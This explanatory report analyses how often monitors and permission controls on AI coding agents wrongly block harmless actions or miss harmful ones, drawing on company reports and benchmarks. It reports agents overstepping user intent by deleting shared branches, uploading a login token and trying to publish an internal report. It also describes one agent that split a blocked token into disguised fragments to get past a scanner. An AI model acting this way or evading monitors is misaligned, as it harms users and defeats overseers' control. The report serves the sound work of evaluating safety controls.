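# Pricing false positives against false negatives in AI safety controls

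## Safety controls on AI agents and their two kinds of error

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, sometimes for hours. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, reads and edits the files of a software project, fetches web pages and runs commands on its user's computer. A safety control is any mechanism that checks an agent's proposed or completed actions and can block, delay or flag them. These controls make two kinds of error, stopping some harmless actions and letting some harmful ones through. A stricter setting usually lets less harm through but stops more harmless work.

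Much of the harm that safety controls are meant to prevent is mundane. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. Agents deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative the user had not intended.

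Claude Code's auto mode checks the agent's proposed commands before they run. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change the system, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Most other commands go to the monitor, the part of a safety control that judges whether an action is harmful. Here the monitor is a separate AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in this mode by default since August 2026. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, can still change the setting or switch the check off.

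OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for Codex. Commands run freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and a reviewer agent approves or denies requests to reach beyond it. In the paper's snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven.

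### Blocking, asking and flagging

A control can respond in several ways to an action it flags as suspicious, and the effect of an error depends on the response. One response is to block the action before it runs. When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to a person.

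Asking holds the action until a person approves it. An operator can require approval for chosen commands regardless of the monitor's verdict. For example, Anthropic's configuration guide shows how to force a prompt before every `git push`, the command that sends code to a shared repository. Asking can also apply to a whole session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a long-running agent and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

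Flagging for later review lets the action run and sends a record of it to a reviewer. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies controls of this type, in which a detector scores the record of each finished session and an alert sends that session to an analyst. Detection may limit the damage or prevent a repetition, but it comes after the action has happened, so a flagging control does not offer the same protection as a blocking control with the same detection figures.

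### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Each checked action is either harmful or benign, and the control either stops it (by a block or a flag) or lets it through. That gives four outcomes. A correct block stops a harmful action and a correct pass lets a benign one run. A false positive is a benign action that the control blocks or flags. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful action that the control lets through. Suppose a control checks 1,000 commands, 20 of them harmful:

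| | Control blocks or flags | Control lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands | 18 correct blocks | 2 false negatives | 20 |
| Benign commands | 49 false positives | 931 correct passes | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of benign actions that the control blocks or flags | 49 of 980 | 5% |
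| False negative rate | Share of harmful actions that the control lets through | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| Recall | Share of harmful actions that the control catches; one minus the false negative rate | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Precision | Share of blocked or flagged actions that were in fact harmful | 18 of 67 | 27% |
| Base rate | Share of all checked actions that are harmful | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |

People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of blocks that are mistakes. In this example, the control wrongly blocks 49 of the 980 benign commands, so its false positive rate is 5%. Those 49 errors make up 73% of its 67 blocks.

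None of these measures can be calculated from a control's logs alone. The logs contain only the bottom row of the counts, 67 stopped and 933 passed, and filling in the rows above takes someone who knows which commands were harmful. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production control for agents, notes that its allow and block rates help to pick out cases worth investigating, but that error rates require examples with known labels. Likewise, someone would have to examine the seven denials and 713 approvals in OpenAI's snapshot to know which were errors.

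The labels also depend on context. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent began deleting branches from the shared repository. The same command would have been benign if the user had named those branches and asked the agent to delete them.

### Why rare harm swamps a good monitor

A monitor's recall is measured only on harmful cases and its false positive rate only on benign ones, so neither changes when harmful cases become rarer, as long as the cases themselves stay similar. Precision does change, and a benchmark from January 2026 shows how large the change can be.

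*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) presents 9,429 records of coding-agent runs, which language models generated from patterns in 127 security incidents. In a "rogue" run, the agent departs from its task at a known step, for example by copying secrets to an outside server. One of the monitors tested, the general-purpose model GPT-4.1-mini with a safety prompt, had a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6% on 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones. With half of the runs rogue, about 94% of its alarms were correct. The paper then projects the same two rates onto its larger test collection, in which 8.1% of runs are rogue, and finds that only about 60% of alarms would be correct.

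With b for the base rate, the calculation is:

precision = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

At a base rate of 8.1%, the formula gives 0.0773 / (0.0773 + 0.0515), or 0.60. The formula also works for other base rates, and the table applies the same monitor to a million runs at several of them.

| Base rate | Rogue runs caught | Rogue runs missed | Clean runs flagged | Precision | False alarms per true one |
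|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 477,000 | 23,000 | 28,000 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 8.1% | 77,274 | 3,726 | 51,464 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 9,540 | 460 | 55,440 | 0.15 | 5.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 5 | 55,994 | 0.0017 | about 590 |

At one harmful run in 10,000, a reviewer would work through some 590 false alarms for each real case. The monitor is as accurate as it was in the top row and still catches more than 95% of the rogue runs, but it also flags 5.6% of the clean runs, which now far outnumber the rogue ones. To get back to one false alarm per true alarm at this base rate, with recall unchanged, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one clean run in 10,500.

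The 590 is rough because the 5.6% rests on about six wrongly flagged runs out of 108, and the number of false alarms is proportional to that rate. The clean runs in this test also closely resembled the rogue ones, with the same task done faithfully, so the monitor may flag ordinary work less often. The mix of benign cases can greatly affect the results. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. With 2% of sessions under attack, its precision was 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives.

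On a mixture of the two, that detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Yet its AUROC, a conventional summary of performance, was a respectable 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so it takes no account of how common attacks are. Most test sets don't reflect how common attacks are either. In the published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports the same problem in its own data. Failures made up 87% of the test runs, and precision was at least 0.97. With a false positive rate of 10% and a recall of 63%, precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did.

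The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the quality of the detector while ignoring how rare the event is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict unethical actions, traces the concept to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1973 work in psychology. The benchmark reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%, which is better than reporting it on a balanced set, but 8% is still high for an agent that seldom misbehaves.

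### Errors per action and errors per session

A false positive rate also needs a unit, because a low rate per check can mean a high rate per task. Anthropic reports a false positive rate of 0.4% per check for its own control. At that rate, if errors are independent, the chance that a long task passes 200 checks of benign commands without a false block is 0.996 to the power of 200, or about 45%, which leaves about a 55% chance of at least one. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after a block. In Claude Code, the agent typically has to retry once after a false positive. Anthropic acknowledges that long tasks would have a serious usability problem if each false positive ended the session.

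Treating a control's errors as independent is convenient but not quite accurate. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) ran episodes in which one AI agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret that the second agent's operator had told it to keep. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, scored each call to the pressured model just before the model wrote its output. Raghav set the probe to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where nobody asked for the secret. Episodes in which the agent refused throughout had a median of 23 scored calls. If errors were independent and occurred at the 5% rate, 69% of these episodes would have at least one flag. The observed share was 59%, because flags clustered in the same episodes.

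That is still most of the harmless episodes. If a flag only sends a call to a reviewer, the 5% is a fair measure of the workload. If a flag halts the agent, the 59% is the relevant figure. To halt only about one refusing episode in twenty, Raghav had to tighten the threshold, and the probe then caught 10 of 38 leaking episodes. At the looser setting it had caught 31 of the 38 leaking calls. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts the stricter way, defining a false alarm as an alarm at any step of a sequence that was safe as a whole.

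Denial rates are reported in different units. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, sees a denial in about 10% of its sessions. This figure includes both correct and incorrect denials, so the share of sessions with a false block is at most about 10%. Because it is measured per session, it cannot be compared directly with a rate per command. Even rates per action can use different denominators. The seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot are about 1% of the actions the reviewer saw and 0.07% of all actions the agents took.

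StepShield reports its figures per run, and the choice of unit also affects the base rate. Its runs average 12.7 steps, so if 8.1% of runs were rogue and each contained a single harmful step, only about 0.6% of steps would be harmful. Scoring by run can also count a false alarm as a success. A rule-based guard in the same study, with 847 text patterns, flagged 86% of the rogue runs, but more than three quarters of its alerts fired on harmless code before anything had gone wrong. Such an alert is correct if it is used to judge the whole run, but a false positive if it is used to block a command. The guard also flagged 78% of clean runs, so its precision at the 8.1% base rate was 0.089, barely above what flagging runs at random would achieve.

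Counting errors by action has its own weakness, because it can miss violations that span several actions. OpenAI describes a case in which a scanner blocked an agent's command because it contained an authentication token. The agent split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them as the program ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. Each step could look acceptable alone, but together they achieved what the block was meant to prevent. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole session, so its errors are most naturally counted by session.

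### Wrong judgments and over-broad rules

False positives have two different causes. The monitor may misjudge the action, or it may assess the action correctly but follow instructions that are too broad.

Monitors raise some false alarms because harmless activity looks like a violation. *TRACE* (2026) studies monitors that read long agent records and finds that their false alarms come mainly from mistaking alarming words, such as "disarm" or "webshell", for actual violations. *StepGuard* (2026) classifies 307 false positives from a guard model, attributing 43.6% to benign uses of sensitive tools and 25.7% to cases where the agent safely handled something suspicious. It suggests improving the training data, in particular by adding more examples of sensitive operations that the user had explicitly authorised.

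An over-broad rule can block harmless actions even when it is applied exactly as written. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample script that refuses any shell command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Programmers routinely clear out temporary folders this way, and the script refuses those commands too. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examines a subtler case, guards that stop an agent from acting on information that has changed since the agent read it. Many such changes are irrelevant to the action. Default settings can also block harmless actions. Claude Code's monitor initially trusts only the current project and its linked repositories, so it blocks a push to another of the company's repositories until the operator lists it as trusted.

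If a control correctly enforces an over-broad policy, the harmless actions it blocks are not errors by its own rules. They are errors only by an independent standard of harm, so a false positive has to be defined as blocking a benign action rather than a permitted one.

A better model, better training data or more context can correct a misjudgment, but not a rule that is too wide, because a more capable monitor will only enforce that rule more reliably. Making the monitor less sensitive is even worse, since it may still block the harmless pushes, which the rule clearly covers, while allowing harmful actions it was less certain about. OpenAI advises operators who find too many mundane actions under review to redraw the sandbox boundary first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. Claude Code's denial notices include the rule that the monitor matched, which helps diagnose the error.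 If the agent needs a destination throughout a task, Anthropic recommends adding it to the list of trusted infrastructure. For a single intended action, the user can state the intent and let the agent retry.

Widening an agent's permissions removes false positives but may add misses. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with `python` lets the agent run almost anything.

*Parallax* (2026) reports a trial of a layered control on 50 legitimate actions from everyday development work. At the strictest setting, the control blocked 18. Fourteen of these were blocked by a classifier trained on the text of attacks, which labelled ordinary file writes and emails as attacks with a confidence of 1.00, so no adjustment of the threshold would have prevented the errors. The other four were blocked by a different evaluator that lacked information about what the agent was doing. The default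 configuration sends the types of action that caused these errors to an evaluator that considers context, and it blocked none of the same 50 actions. The improvement came from changing which component judged which actions, although a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a false positive rate of several percent.

Repairs of this sort are worth making before anyone argues about strictness, since they can reduce one error without adding to the other, but they do not remove every false positive. Anthropic warns in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that its classifier may let risky actions through when the user's intent is ambiguous, and may occasionally block benign ones. A request to tidy up a repository could mean a harmless deletion or a disastrous one, so a control that treats all such requests alike must either stop some good work or accept some damage. If one run in 10,000 were rogue, the StepShield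 monitor would stop about 590 clean runs for each rogue run it caught. That could be well worth it if the rogue run would have wiped a company's records, but absurd if it would have wasted ten minutes of someone's time. To decide whether to accept that many false alarms, a team needs both the error rates and a cost ratio, which is a judgment of how many blocked benign actions one prevented harmful action is worth.

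## How the error rates are measured

To measure a control's error rates, a team runs it on actions already labeled benign or harmful. Ordinary traffic contains many benign actions but very few harmful ones, so the false positive and false negative rates that a company publishes for a control usually come from different sets of actions. This causes much of the disagreement between published figures.

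### Separate test sets for the two errors

Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. The monitor blocks an action only if both stages reject it. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from both stages because they might lead the monitor to a bad decision. It also withholds tool output, where an attacker could plant instructions.

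Anthropic tested this design on three sets of actions. The first contains 10,000 real tool calls (commands and other requests to software) from its employees' sessions. The second contains 52 real overeager actions that an employee denied or someone flagged afterwards. The third contains 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, for example by pushing code to an untrusted repository, many of them disguised.

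| Test set | Error | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it can't add false positives or remove misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to. A user who writes "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch.

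OpenAI also used different data for the two errors. To measure friction, Trębacz and colleagues took sandbox-exit requests that users inside the company had approved in March 2026. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. To measure safety, they used synthetic cases, because real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the synthetic overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations.

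The reviewer also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, which redirect an agent through instructions hidden in material it reads. That figure covers only attacks that run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. Recall fell to 90.2% when the remaining categories, such as destructive deletion and data tampering, were included. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to deny, and that the company's researchers often agreed. The nine-point difference therefore depends largely on what the testers counted as an attack. The reviewer reached 96.1% on another test, MonitoringBench, but there it passed if it would have rejected at least one action in a run, which is easier than catching each harmful action.

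The miss rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's controls aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's missed 9.7% of invented cases (90.3% recall), while Anthropic's missed 17% of real cases and 5.7% of Anthropic's own invented cases. The two controls also cover different things, since OpenAI's reviews only requests to leave the sandbox.

### How much 52 cases can show

Seventeen per cent of 52 is nine missed actions. Another 52 actions of the same kind might have produced six misses or thirteen, and a confidence interval expresses how far such luck could have moved the result. The Wilson interval suits small samples. For an observed rate p in n cases, its 95% limits are:

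(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For nine missed overeager actions in 52, this gives a miss rate of about 9% to 30%. The larger test sets give much narrower intervals of 4.4% to 7.3% for the synthetic leaks and 0.3% to 0.5% for the false positive rate on real traffic. Anthropic would need about 600 real cases to measure a miss rate of 17% to within three percentage points. Even a perfect score on the 52 cases would have proved little, since a control that misses 5% of such actions has a 7% chance of catching all 52.

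The first-stage figure of 6.6% does not match a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over repeated runs, but Anthropic does not explain it.

The interval also assumes that the cases are independent and were not used to build the control. Several actions from one session would carry less information than the same number from separate sessions. Anthropic tuned the first stage on these same 52 actions, then used them to compare options for what the monitor should read. Tuning on a test set tends to make results look better than they are, so a fresh set might well show more misses.

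### Why independent tests find more misses

The highest published miss rate for Claude Code's control is several times Anthropic's own figure. It comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, for which Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AmPermBench from 128 requests for routine maintenance: cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, deleting stored files and cleaning up branches. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves the exact targets, the extent of the change or the risk unclear. They gave each request to Claude Code once and judged the 253 resulting actions that changed something. The control let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (19.8%).

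The choice of tasks explains part of the gap. Ambiguous requests test how well the monitor judges consent, which is where Anthropic had already found most of its misses. The monitor was more likely to flag commands with many targets than a precise deletion of one branch belonging to someone else. When the requests concerned live systems instead of development copies, the false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, yet the control missed 74.7% of the unauthorised actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and do not regard the two figures as contradictory.

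The error rates also depend on which actions are counted. In AmPermBench, project files held the records of jobs and stored objects, and when the agent did not find the expected command-line tool, it often edited those files directly. Claude Code's fixed rules allow such edits without consulting the monitor, so each unauthorised edit counts as a miss and each authorised one as a correct pass. Of the 253 actions, 93 were such edits, 51 of them unauthorised. If only the 160 actions that reached the monitor count, the miss rate falls to 64 of 91, or 70.3%, but the false positive rate rises to 22 of 69, or 31.9%. The rates for all 253 actions describe the whole control, which is what an operator experiences, while the rates for the 160 describe the monitor alone. Retries also distort the count. After a block on restarting several services, the agent tried them one at a time, and each new block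 counted as another false positive.

AmPermBench also labels actions differently. For every request, the researchers fixed in advance which targets the user had authorised and which the agent had to leave alone. The monitor did not have this list and could not look up who owned a job, because it does not read tool output. An AI judge, Claude Opus, compared each action with the list. Human annotators checked 50 of its judgments and disputed six. Reversing those six would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%, but if people disputed all the judge's labels at the same rate, about 30 of the 253 labels would be in doubt.

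In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this argument about labels by building their cases in pairs. In each of 102 dangerous tasks, a user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin's command is always a false positive. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 3.9% of the twins, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the monitor, so these figures reflect Anthropic's rules and procedure more than the product its customers use.

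The 62.7% also depends on what the agent does, so it is not a miss rate. Even with no control, only 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, because the agent sometimes avoided the damage by itself. The test is also hard because a monitor that reads only the request and the command has almost no way to tell a dangerous task from its twin. When Wu and colleagues gave their own monitor the full dialogue but no evidence of what the command did, it blocked 61.8% of the twins. With a report of the command's effects in a trial run, it blocked 1.0% of the twins and caught the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. They left out OpenAI's reviewer because most of the harm in their tasks happens inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would never be consulted.

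Small choices in the test procedure can matter as much as the tasks. To measure auto mode, *Ajar* (2026) made the agent propose a chosen tool call by putting an instruction in the system prompt, which the agent receives before the user's first message. When the same instruction was moved into the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, as one might expect from a monitor that treats the user's words as authorisation. The agent also declined to issue some of the calls, so those cases never reached the monitor and were left out of its score. Auto mode was therefore tested on fewer cases than the rival defences.

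### False alarms as a share of all alarms

Some studies report the share of alarms that are false (one minus the precision) rather than the share of benign actions that are flagged. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, collected 510 alarms that monitors had raised on records of agent runs, and found that 239 of them concerned safe runs. The share of false alarms ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across four combinations of monitor and benchmark. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, which is a share of benign actions.

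Claude Code's control could look even worse by the same measure. If its monitor checked 100,000 commands, 100 of them harmful, and Anthropic's false positive rate of 0.4% and false negative rate of 17% held, it would block 83 harmful commands and about 400 benign ones, so 83% of its blocks would be mistakes.

The share of false alarms also changes with the test set, even for the same monitor. AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B raised 269 alarms on one benchmark, and 45% were false. On another, Agent-SafetyBench, it raised 2,427, and 9% were false. For Granite Guardian, IBM's monitor, the share fell from 58% to 26% between two benchmarks. The share varies just as widely between kinds of harm. On Agent-SafetyBench, 54% of the alarms about unsafe information or misinformation were false, against 9% of those about physical harm. A team therefore can't use any of these percentages to predict the share of false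 alarms in its own traffic.

Yan and colleagues also describe a method for finding false alarms sooner, which learns from a few runs that people have verified as safe and then ranks alarms by how likely they are to be false. On average, about 23 of the top 27 alarms in this ranking were false, compared with 12 when alarms were ranked by the monitor's own scores. The ranking helps a team clear a queue or find a rule to repair. To estimate how many alarms are false, however, the team needs a random sample, because alarms near the top of the ranking are more likely to be false than alarms overall.

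### User approval as a label

Users' approvals and rejections are a faster way to label thousands of commands as benign or harmful than labelling by hand, but they are unreliable. Users approve nearly everything, including most of the harmful commands, and they reject some harmless ones because they have changed their minds or prefer another method.

The table gives an invented example in which users approve 97% of 10,000 commands. The control actually blocks 1% of benign commands and misses 10% of harmful ones.

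| Commands | Number | Control blocks | Control lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, user rejects | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmful, user approves | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| Benign, user rejects | 290 | 3 | 287 |
| Benign, user approves | 9,610 | 96 | 9,514 |

When user approval is the label, the "benign" set has 9,700 commands, and the control blocks 177 of them. The measured false positive rate is 1.8%, nearly double the true rate, because 81 correct blocks count as errors. The control lets through 288 of the 300 commands in the "harmful" set, so the measured miss rate is 96% instead of 10%. Almost all of those supposed misses are harmless commands that the user didn't want.

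A team could remove the harmless rejections by inspecting all 300, but the measured miss rate may then be too low instead of too high. The ten harmful commands that remain are the ones that users noticed. If they are also the most blatant, the control may catch all ten and have a measured miss rate of zero, even though it misses ten of the 90 that users approved. The bias in the false positive rate can also reverse. If users tend to reject the same alarming but harmless commands that the monitor blocks, the "benign" set excludes those false positives and the measured rate is too low.

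These biases affect the companies' figures. OpenAI took user-approved requests as its standard, so the 0.9% that Auto-review denied may include some harmful requests that users had approved. In that case its true false positive rate is lower, unless Auto-review would also have denied many of the harmless requests that users rejected. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions resemble the inspected list, since each was included because somebody noticed it. If unnoticed actions are harder for the control to recognise, it misses more than 17% of all overeager actions. Anthropic does not explain how it established that its 10,000 ordinary calls were benign. If it counted every block as an error, some of the roughly 40 blocks were probably correct, which would put the true rate a little below 0.4%.

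### Estimating misses in live traffic

False positives are fairly easy to count once a control is running, because they are all among the blocked actions, which are few, and users have a reason to complain about them. When harm is rare, nearly all checked actions are benign, so a team can estimate the false positive rate by reviewing the blocks and dividing the number of mistaken ones by the number of actions checked. User overrides help identify possible mistakes, though an override shows only that the user thought the action was safe. OpenAI's documentation describes a command that lets a user approve one denied action for a single retry. Codex also reports timeouts separately from denials, and a team that combined the two would count technical failures as false positives.

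There is no such list of misses. In the example of 100,000 commands, the 17 missed ones are among the about 99,500 that the control allowed, and a reviewer who checked 10,000 of those at random would expect to find one or two. Known incidents are a poor substitute. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its evaluation of a code-review model. The test set contained only problems that people had already found, so it could not be used to check whether the model's new findings were correct.

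Companies therefore plant dangerous actions and count how many the control catches. In a study Anthropic reported in August 2026, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, a miss rate of 11%, while the testers stopped 143. The Wilson interval for the miss rate is 9% to 13%, or wider if many testers received the same command. The 11% rate isn't evidence of an improvement on the earlier 17%, because a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than an overeager one that the user partly asked for.

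In another test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the monitor against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested it on attacks it had withheld. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a rate for real traffic, because the attacks were built to defeat the monitor. It did not publish a matching false positive rate, so part of the improvement may have come from the monitor flagging more activity overall.

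Attack tests can also make a control look effective when the agent itself resisted the attacks. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, attempted 720 prompt injections against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with the monitor switched off, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09%, so the monitor had almost nothing to catch. The comparison is more informative for OpenAI's system, where the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results in August.

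Anthropic has also looked for real harm by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. In 2.4% of the flagged sessions run in auto mode, the model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Because this is a share of flagged sessions, it is not a miss rate, and it excludes any harm the pipeline overlooked.

When a monitor has two stages, a team can find misses more efficiently by searching the actions that the first stage flagged and the second released. With Anthropic's rates, this group would hold about 8,100 of the 100,000 commands in the example and about ten of the 17 misses, or one miss in 800 commands. The 91,400 commands that passed the first stage outright would contain about one miss in 13,000. Reviewing a thousand released commands would turn up only about one miss on average, but that is several times the yield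 of a random search. To estimate the miss rate, the team has to sample both groups and scale each result up to the size of its group. If it searched only the released commands, it would count everything the first stage overlooked as safe.

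## What each kind of error costs

The cost of an error depends on much more than the monitor. Depending on what the control does next, the same mistaken block may delay an agent by a few seconds or wipe out an engineer's progress from overnight. A missed action may overwrite a scratch file or lead a government to close a public website. To compare the two kinds of error, a team needs a common unit. Staff time works well for most false positives, and the team can convert money into staff time at an hourly rate.

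### The parts of a false positive's cost

When a control wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually tries something else. The retry uses some computing time but nobody's attention. It also delays the task, which matters only if someone is waiting for the result. Interrupting the user is worse, because they have to read the request, judge whether it is safe and then get back to other work.

Sometimes the agent finds no acceptable alternative and abandons part of the task or leaves it for a person to do. This is the only possible outcome for sending code or secrets to an outside destination, which Anthropic designed its monitor never to approve. A user with a good reason to send them must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

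False blocks also reduce operators' trust in the control. An operator who has seen many of them is more likely to ignore the next block or switch the control off, so part of the harm from false blocks comes later, as misses.

The companies talk about interruptions more than the other costs. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under its previous default. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests. That figure doesn't establish how much interruptions reduce output, since the people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive.

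### What happens after a block

A false positive does the most damage when it stops the session. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about an agent that started at 10 p.m., worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests to review in the morning. If a false positive had ended that session at 10:15, Zhou would have lost almost seven hours of the agent's work. Asking the user would have been no better, because the question would have waited until morning. During the day, the same question might take only a few minutes.

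Claude Code and Codex normally return the refusal to the agent instead, and Anthropic adds an instruction not to work around the block. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted someone under manual approval. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the proportions depend on how people use the agent and configure its sandbox.

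OpenAI gives no figure for the time an interruption takes, so the following example uses assumed ones:

- 1 minute of staff time if the agent finds another route, because someone later has to check a slightly different result
- 10 minutes if the agent asks the user
- 45 minutes if the session stops and someone has to notice, restart it and recover the lost work

The example also assumes that five of the seven denials were false positives. Some of the denials may have stopped harmful actions, and any time spent on those is part of protecting against harm, not time lost to error.

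| Response to a block | Staff time for five false positives | Average per false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the session | 225 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Ask the user | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Return the refusal to the agent | 14 to 32 minutes | 2.8 to 6.4 minutes |

The last row is a range because the snapshot doesn't show which denials were mistaken. The total is lowest if the five errors include all four denials that Codex worked around, and highest if they include all three that led to a question. The minutes are guesses, but the order of the rows would change only if an interruption took less time than a retry or more time than a restart.

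Reviewing the 720 prompts under manual approval would take 120 hours at ten minutes each, and nobody would spend that long. If users click through in an assumed 15 seconds each, the total falls to three hours, but they skip the careful reading that made the prompts useful.

### Repeated denials

The harm from a false block depends on how many denials came before it. A refusal may lead only to a quick retry, but after three denials in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. In headless mode, where no one can answer, it ends the process instead.

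A retry often resembles the action that the monitor has just rejected, so it may well fail for the same reason, as the repeated service restarts in AmPermBench did. Three particular benign commands in a row may therefore all be blocked more often than the roughly one time in 16 million expected if errors were independent and occurred at Anthropic's rate of 0.4%.

If each retry after a false block has a 10% chance of another false block, only 1% of first blocks reach the limit of three in a row. With the minutes assumed above, the average time lost is about 1.1 minutes if a user is present and 1.4 minutes in headless mode. If the chance of another block is 50%, a quarter of first blocks reach the limit, and the average rises to 3.3 minutes with a user present and 12 minutes in headless mode. A false positive can therefore waste several times as much time in an unattended job, even with the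 same monitor and error rate.

Retries are limited because they also give a harmful agent more chances. If the monitor misses 17% of harmful attempts and an agent keeps making equally harmful ones, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. This is a pessimistic case because it assumes independent errors and an agent that ignores the instruction to find a safer path. Still, the risk grows with each retry, so a team can't simply allow unlimited retries to reduce the disruption from false positives. OpenAI also stops a session automatically after repeated denials.

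### The parts of a false negative's cost

How serious a false negative is depends on how severe the damage is, whether anyone can reverse the damage, whether a later safeguard catches the problem in time, and who is hurt.

The harm a command does depends on what it destroys. `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to their last saved version, which is harmless if there are no unsaved changes but can otherwise erase a day's work. Anthropic now shows its monitor the state of the repository before such a command runs. Leaks are harder to reverse than most deletions. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, taking the page down would not have recovered any copies outsiders had made.

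Later safeguards lower the expected cost of a miss:

expected cost = c × cost of repair + (1 − c) × cost of the full damage

Here c is the chance that a later safeguard catches the action in time to repair the damage. Suppose an agent deletes a shared branch. Restoring it takes one hour if a colleague or a backup system has a recent copy. Otherwise, rewriting the work takes 40 hours. With an assumed 90% chance of a recent copy, the expected repair time is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40, or 4.9 hours. With a 50% chance, it is 20.5 hours. A team that improves its backups therefore reduces the expected time lost to each miss without changing the monitor.

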